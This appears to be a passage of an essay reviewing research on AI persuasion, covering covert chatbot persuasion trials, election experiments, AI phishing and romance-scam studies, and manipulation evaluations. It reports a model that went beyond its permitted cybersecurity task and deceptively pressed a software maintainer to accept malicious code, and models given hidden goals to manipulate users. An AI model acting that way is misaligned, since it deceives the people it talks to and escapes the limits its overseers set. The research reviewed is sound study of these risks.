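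By this argument, AI should do well in a ten-minute conversation, and it does. Winning somebody's loyalty over a year is more like running a company. But a persuader doesn't have to plan the whole year in advance. A romance scammer, for example, reads each day's reply and adjusts. Long-range unpredictability makes elaborate schemes more likely to fail, but it is less of an obstacle to someone who can keep adjusting.

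Barak and Edelman are especially sceptical about social manipulation. They write that anyone who has tried to part a dog from a bone knows "the diminishing returns that an intelligence advantage has in such a situation". But people do get bones away from dogs, often by offering something tastier, so the example is partly about resources again. It also leaves out persuasion by argument, which works on adults but not on dogs.

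Their most useful point may be that they compare an AI that has long-term aims with people who have their own AI tools, rather than with people working alone. In persuasion, such a tool could act as the defence lawyer in the courtroom example, by checking claims and pointing out what the persuader left out. None of the listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had such a tool.

### How much persuaders differ

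*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the case that there is more room above the best human persuaders. It accepts that chance sets some limit to performance, but sees no reason why that limit should fall at the level of the best humans. The most talented person in a village of 100 will lose to the most talented in a city of a million. Someone who had only seen the village could not have imagined the charisma of a Reagan or a Jobs, and the paper argues that we make the same mistake if we treat the best persuaders so far as the best possible. It concedes that forecasting may be fairly close to its maximum, but notes that anyone who had declared a limit in 1980 would since have seen better forecasters and methods surpass it.

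The 2026 experiments allow a rough check on how much persuaders differ. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and invited about the best tenth to compete against AI. Those who took part moved listeners by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for unselected ordinary people, though practice and larger bonuses must account for some of the difference. But within a group, individuals typically differed by less than a point. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was 4.0 points below the AI.

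The AI did much better than these people, so their narrow spread reflects the limit for people who have to type, not the limit of the task. Good runners also finish a race close together, but their times don't show how fast a cyclist could go. Persuaders probably differ more in person, where voice and looks count.

An AI could also gain by combining the strengths of several people. In an invented example, one canvasser moves older listeners by 8 points and younger ones by 4, while another does the reverse. With an equal mix of listeners, each averages 6. A system that could imitate whichever canvasser suited the listener would average 8, even though it did no better with either group than the better canvasser. The gain depends on how differently people respond to the same approach. It looks small so far, since information about the listener added only 0.4 points in the large 2025 project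 on AI persuaders.

### The argument from evolution

Some people expect persuasion to leave less room than chess for AI to surpass the best humans, because of evolution. Our ancestors probably had more children if they could win allies, partners and arguments, whereas skill at games like chess helped hardly any of them do so. Natural selection may therefore have pushed people much closer to the limit in persuasion than in chess or algebra. It should also have made listeners harder to fool, because anybody who believed every rival would have been at a disadvantage.

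The AI Futures Project replies that life on the savannah never rewarded the best possible forecasting score, so there is no reason to think that humans achieved it. This argument is weaker for persuasion, which life on the savannah surely did reward. But natural selection favours people for being better than their neighbours, which doesn't require them to be as good as possible. It also had to work with human bodies. People can hold only one conversation at a time and forget most of what they read, and selection could not have enabled them to answer every doubt with 300 relevant words in under a second.

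People's defences against persuasion may also work better against human speakers than against machines. A long, careful answer from a person suggests they took some trouble, while an AI can write one to anybody with almost no effort. Listeners might learn to discount such answers, but there is little sign of this yet. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Evolution is a reasonable basis for expecting a smaller gap between AI and people in persuasion than in chess, but a weak basis for expecting no gap.

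### Comparing the leads

The gap does look smaller, but comparing points of opinion with Elo ratings requires a common measure. One option is how often the stronger side wins a single contest. For persuasion, this would be the probability that a listener who talks to the AI moves further toward the speaker's position than a similar listener who talks to a human expert.

Let d be the AI's average lead and s the standard deviation of individual listeners' shifts, which measures how much they vary. If the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the difference between the two listeners has a standard deviation of s√2, and

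chance that the AI's listener moves further = Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The AI's lead over experts was about 5 points. Assume that s is 20, which is a guess. Then 5/28.3 is 0.18, and the chance is about 57%. With s at 10 it would be 64%, and with s at 30 it would be 55%.

One result allows a check without guessing the spread. Among listeners who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that this is 16.5 percentage points more than after talking to a person. If the AI and a person each talk to one such listener, and a persuader wins when only their own listener converts and draws otherwise, the AI's expected score is 0.5 + 0.165/2, or about 58%. The human persuaders included ordinary people as well as experts, and a listener who started at 45 out of 100 had to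 move only slightly to count as converted.

| Contest | Stronger side's expected score | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish against Carlsen at his best, one game | 99% | about 800 |
| Pluribus against poker professionals, 100 hands | 58% | about 60 |
| AI against human experts, one conversation (assumed spread) | 57% | about 50 |
| AI against human persuaders, converting an opponent | 58% | about 60 |

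In a single contest, AI's lead at persuasion is therefore much more like its lead at poker than its lead at chess. As in poker, the lead becomes more reliable with repetition. Assuming the same spread, if the AI and an expert each talked to 100 people, the average shift would be larger among the AI's listeners about 96% of the time.

The opinion scale is too short for a gap like the one in chess. The AI would need a lead of about 66 points to come out ahead in 99% of single conversations, but a listener who starts at 50 can rise by only 50. Its lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among listeners who were fairly opposed at the start and 3.7 among those who were already fairly favourable. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those who already agreed may have had less room to move.

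A small lead today is also poor evidence of a low ceiling. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it scored 3½ points out of 6, or 58%. Six games are far too few to measure a difference in strength, but nobody could have predicted from that result that chess engines would now lead the best humans by 800 rating points.

But AI probably can't extend its lead much by writing more in the same time. It already sends about 1,900 words in a conversation of around 14 minutes, and someone who reads 240 words a minute and never stops to type could read only about 3,400. The slowed AI lost roughly 2.6 points each time its number of claims was halved. If the same rate held for adding claims, filling every minute with text would add about 2 points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people given too many facts may stop taking them in. To gain more, an AI would have to make better choices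 about what to say or get more of the person's time.

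## From a study conversation to influence in the world

In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the researchers bought the listener's time. They paid people to spend about a quarter of an hour on a subject they hadn't picked, with nobody there to argue the other side, and the listeners lost little or nothing by changing their minds. A charity that phones the widow has none of these advantages. For its call to bring in money, several things have to happen in order:

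1. **Reach.** The charity has her number and the call gets through.
2. **Attention.** She picks up and stays on the line.
3. **Trust.** She believes that the caller works for the charity.
4. **Belief.** She comes to think that its work deserves her money.
5. **Action.** She reads out her card number.
6. **Persistence.** She doesn't cancel the payment next month.

The chances of getting through each step multiply, so if half the people who reached each step got through it, one in 64 would get through all six. A perfect arguer, who never failed at the fourth step, would raise that to one in 32 and could raise it further only by improving at another step. The experiments in which AI did better than people mostly tested the fourth step.

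### Getting a conversation started

Few people want to talk politics with a machine. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese article about a news feature in the journal *Science*, reports that 73 out of 8,000 people were willing to. A few American campaigns tried chatbots in text messages before the November 2026 midterm elections. Tadepalli cites one campaign's report that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10–20% of those stayed for an hour or more. That is two or three in every thousand of the voters targeted. Most of the study conversations lasted only about a quarter of an hour, and more voters probably stayed that long.

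Reaching people also costs money. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching them, costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. The saving would be far larger if words were the main expense, because an AI produces them for almost nothing.

A company with a popular chatbot doesn't have this problem, because its users come to it. But they rarely come to talk about elections. In the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterms, elections or voting came up in roughly 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. The chatbot could raise the subject itself, but this can be obvious, as it was in May 2025 when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about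 baseball and sinus treatment.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company might try something subtler. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well that would work. They built a chatbot app with web search, voice and the other usual features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks, and paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week:

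- The first group had an ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The second had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The third had an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits into everyday talk about jobs and money. These were the effects compared with people who heard no argument:

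| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% range | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Shift on a five-point opinion scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |

On the first measure, the covert effect could easily be zero. On the opinion scale it was just large enough to be statistically significant.

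Much of the difference came from the attention step. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then gave everyone a daily economics story and some suggested topics, and the share rose to 60%. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and the sentences about it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

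The rarity of covert arguments only partly explains their weaker effect. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for people who never received the argument, the covert effect doubled but was still only about a fifth of the open one. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A remark about basic income during a chat about household bills apparently persuades people less than a proper argument does.

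The comparison also favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. They measured the covert effect in a final survey, when many of the remarks were days or weeks old. Among people who'd had an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the covert effect was nearly three times as large as in the whole group. This is only weak evidence, since those people weren't a random selection, but it suggests that forgetting explains some of the gap between 1 point and 21.

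### Trusting the speaker

The covert group noticed something, because they rated the chatbot slightly more biased than the first group did and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't send noticeably fewer messages during the eight weeks, but the researchers were paying them to take part. Customers who pay for a chatbot might leave.

Suspecting bias did little to protect people once a conversation had begun. Participants thought the openly persuasive chatbot was far more biased than the covert one, yet it influenced them about ten times as much. Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think their partner is an AI, which may be part of the reason.

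A familiar assistant could be more persuasive than a stranger, so one-off experiments may underestimate the danger. The evidence on this is thin. Average trust in the app rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 over the first four weeks. The covert argument had more effect on people who trusted the app, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Four weeks is also short, since some people will use one assistant for years.

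### Changing firmly held beliefs

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on harder subjects than basic income: the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. They randomly assigned voters to a short conversation with an AI that supported one side. In the United States, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points.

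Those American shifts are small, but they are several times larger than the usual effect of a political advertisement. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it didn't need to hide its purpose. It is unclear whether the AI would do as well in a real campaign, because a Trump supporter at home has little reason to spend several minutes with a chatbot that is arguing for Harris.

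Accuracy also suffered. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who discuss the experiments in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, warn that a model told to be truthful can still spread more falsehoods for one side than for the other, because it knows more about one of them.

Conspiracy theories should be even harder to argue people out of, since believers often have an answer ready for every objection. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then argued against each person's reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and Linch notes that the drop lasted at least two months.

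Huxiu reports that a flaw was later found in the team's analysis. The general finding doesn't depend on that analysis alone, because Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations over nine trials of such conversations, a larger effect than that of the open conversation about basic income. But Costello's team didn't test human persuaders on the same task, so the result shows that AI can shift a stubborn belief but doesn't show that it does so better than a patient and well-informed person.

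### From opinions to actions

The fifth step is separate from the fourth. In two experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to people in the UK about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group talked to an AI about something neutral. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

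The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero (0.05) across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight instructions in the second.

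Correlations based on so few points are very imprecise. With 15, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5 would be compatible with the result, and with eight the range is wider still. Two other findings make a stronger case that opinions and actions respond to different things:

- Telling the AI to give people information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight instructions for getting signatures. It added 16.2 points, against 23.7 for an instruction that let the AI combine all the approaches.
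- Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

A party organiser would expect the second finding, because winning over an opponent and getting a supporter to turn out are different jobs. The first finding is a reason not to assume that the AI's lead over the debaters extends to actions, though Claude did beat the canvassers at raising small donations.

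Signing a petition takes a minute and leads to some unwanted email. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing more consequential behaviour next, such as vaccination or a change of diet.

### How long the effects last

The experiments differ a great deal on how quickly the effect of a conversation fades:

| What the AI argued about | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
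| Conspiracy theories (Costello, Pennycook and Rand) | Two months | Most or all |
| Whether social media is good or bad (Velez and colleagues) | Three weeks | About 60% |
| Election candidates (Lin and colleagues) | More than a month | About a third |
| UK policies (the experiments with debaters and canvassers) | Five to ten months | About 14% |

These figures don't form a single curve because the subjects, models and measures all differ. Someone who learns that their main evidence for a conspiracy is wrong may lose it for good, while someone who hears a one-sided case for a candidate then faces months of advertisements and relatives arguing the opposite. That would explain the order of the table, but nobody has tested it. Persistence matters little to a swindler, who needs the victim to believe him only until the money arrives.

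### Manipulation and fraud

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies from anonymous accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly credit replies that change their minds. One account posed as a rape victim, which none of the AI persuaders above did. Others posed as a trauma counsellor and as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to Linch, the accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of the forum's users.

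The forum's users hadn't agreed to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed AI. Some users presumably took a stranger's account of a rape seriously, and perhaps replied with their own. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash, so its results have had less scrutiny than published results would have had.

Linch calls the experiment unethical but thinks its lies made it more realistic than most, because people who manipulate others for gain lie too. It was also more realistic because human users were replying to the same posts. But people who post on the forum have asked for an argument and promised to consider changing their minds, two conditions that a paid study also supplies. In a test by OpenAI, hired raters put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from the forum. The invented life stories might explain the gap between 78 and 98, but the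 two tests differed in too many ways to be sure.

Researchers have tested fraud more carefully, though in small studies. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent 101 volunteers phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a link. The AI's emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, while generic phishing emails got 12%. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues studied romance scams, in which a swindler courts the victim by text before asking for money. In a week-long messaging experiment with 22 people, 46% complied with a request from an AI and 18% with one from a human operator.

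The romance experiment's sample of twenty-two is tiny, but it is the only experiment here in which an AI had to build trust with someone over several days and then use that trust, and the AI did better than the people at both. This counts against the idea that AI's advantage is limited to quick exchanges of facts. Neither experiment could put anyone's savings at risk, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest remains mostly untested at high stakes.

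Google DeepMind has run the largest tests of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation by its method, as Simon does. Its 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, had to choose between two health supplements, divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or take a position on a public policy. A third of them read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics with half of these people and not to deceive the other half.

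In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it wasn't. Yet the two versions usually changed about the same number of minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of belief, but the model may have used them when it was already failing to persuade. The model beat the cards most clearly on investments and least clearly on health, where the version told not to deceive was sometimes less effective than the cards. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

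Manipulation didn't reliably give Gemini an extra advantage over ordinary one-sided argument. That is mildly reassuring about the methods tested, but it suggests that checking for manipulative language could miss dangerous persuasion, since a model could do as much harm without it. Akbulut and colleagues had no human persuaders to compare with Gemini, and they couldn't ethically let anyone come to real harm.

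AI systems have also begun to try manipulation outside such studies. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident from the summer of 2026. During a cybersecurity test, a model went beyond its permitted task and used deceptive tactics to try to get a volunteer who maintained a piece of public software to accept malicious code. The institute also lists reports of extremist groups using AI to recruit and of state-linked workers using it to get jobs under false identities, but adds that such cases don't show how effective AI influence is.

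### The missing effects

Tadepalli looked for real-world effects of AI persuasion and found almost nothing, though one might expect some by now if campaigns and governments can all buy a persuader that beats champion debaters. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the midterms, and Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of that, lost heavily. If the advertisements had won over voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

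Foreign influence operations also seem to do poorly. OpenAI's first report on groups that misused ChatGPT for propaganda covered five groups, and none rose above the second level on a six-level scale of how far such material spreads. Several had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli concludes that the experiments test persuasion in "easy-mode", with listeners who volunteer their attention and tend to trust the AI.

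Simon reaches a similar view. He accepts the experimental results and calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks it is harder to get someone's attention or to shift a view they already hold. The evidence supports him on attention. He is only partly right about existing views, given the results on conspiracy theories, though those results came from people who had agreed to listen.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, separates how persuasive AI is in experiments from how persuasive it is in the world at large, two questions that the others tend to treat as one. Linch ranks AI between professionals and the very best people in experiments, but only between the median person and the median professional in the world at large. As evidence for the lower rating, Linch notes that fundraisers, marketers and others who persuade for a living have taken up AI no faster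 than other office workers, whereas programmers, whose work AI does very well, took it up very quickly.

There are three replies to this, and they aren't equally good.

One explanation is that adoption takes time. Hackenburg's team published their results on debaters and canvassers in June 2026, less than five months before the midterms, and few campaigns tried chatbots. Most of the spending Tadepalli describes went on advertisements, which are one-way messages, but AI's clearest advantage is in conversation. The election result is therefore weak evidence about the kind of persuasion the experiments measured. The slow uptake among professional persuaders is harder to explain, though many of them work by phone or in person, where nobody has shown that AI is better.

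Another reply is that successful covert persuasion would be hard to see. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, which are probably the clumsier ones, and its first report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker. Tadepalli also doubts that anyone has changed their mind because of a bot account on social media, but a person who had would probably not know that the account was a bot. ChangeMyView's users learned about the Zurich accounts from the researchers. But this reply could be used to explain away any absence of evidence, so it shouldn't count for much. It works for small or scattered effects, such as fraud against individuals who are too ashamed to report it. A propaganda campaign that changed millions of votes would be difficult to hide from pollsters. If a company secretly changed its chatbot's instructions, the answers would change too, and outsiders could check for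 this by asking the same questions every week.

Small effects can still matter when enough people receive them. Suppose a campaign sends chatbot messages to a million voters, 1.7% respond, and those who respond shift as far as people did after the open conversation about basic income. Then 17,000 people respond and about 3,600 change sides. This estimate is generous, because views on a candidate are much harder to shift than views on basic income, but some elections are decided by fewer votes. For a company with 50 million users, a shift of 1 percentage point would be half a million people. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of the size they found could matter in a close election, but they expect it to be smaller on a subject that voters care more about.

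Competition also limits AI's influence. If both parties use equally persuasive chatbots, much of the effect should cancel out, as it does when both buy advertisements. The exception is when a company's own assistant does the persuading, because the other side can't join that conversation and users would have to take their doubts to someone else.
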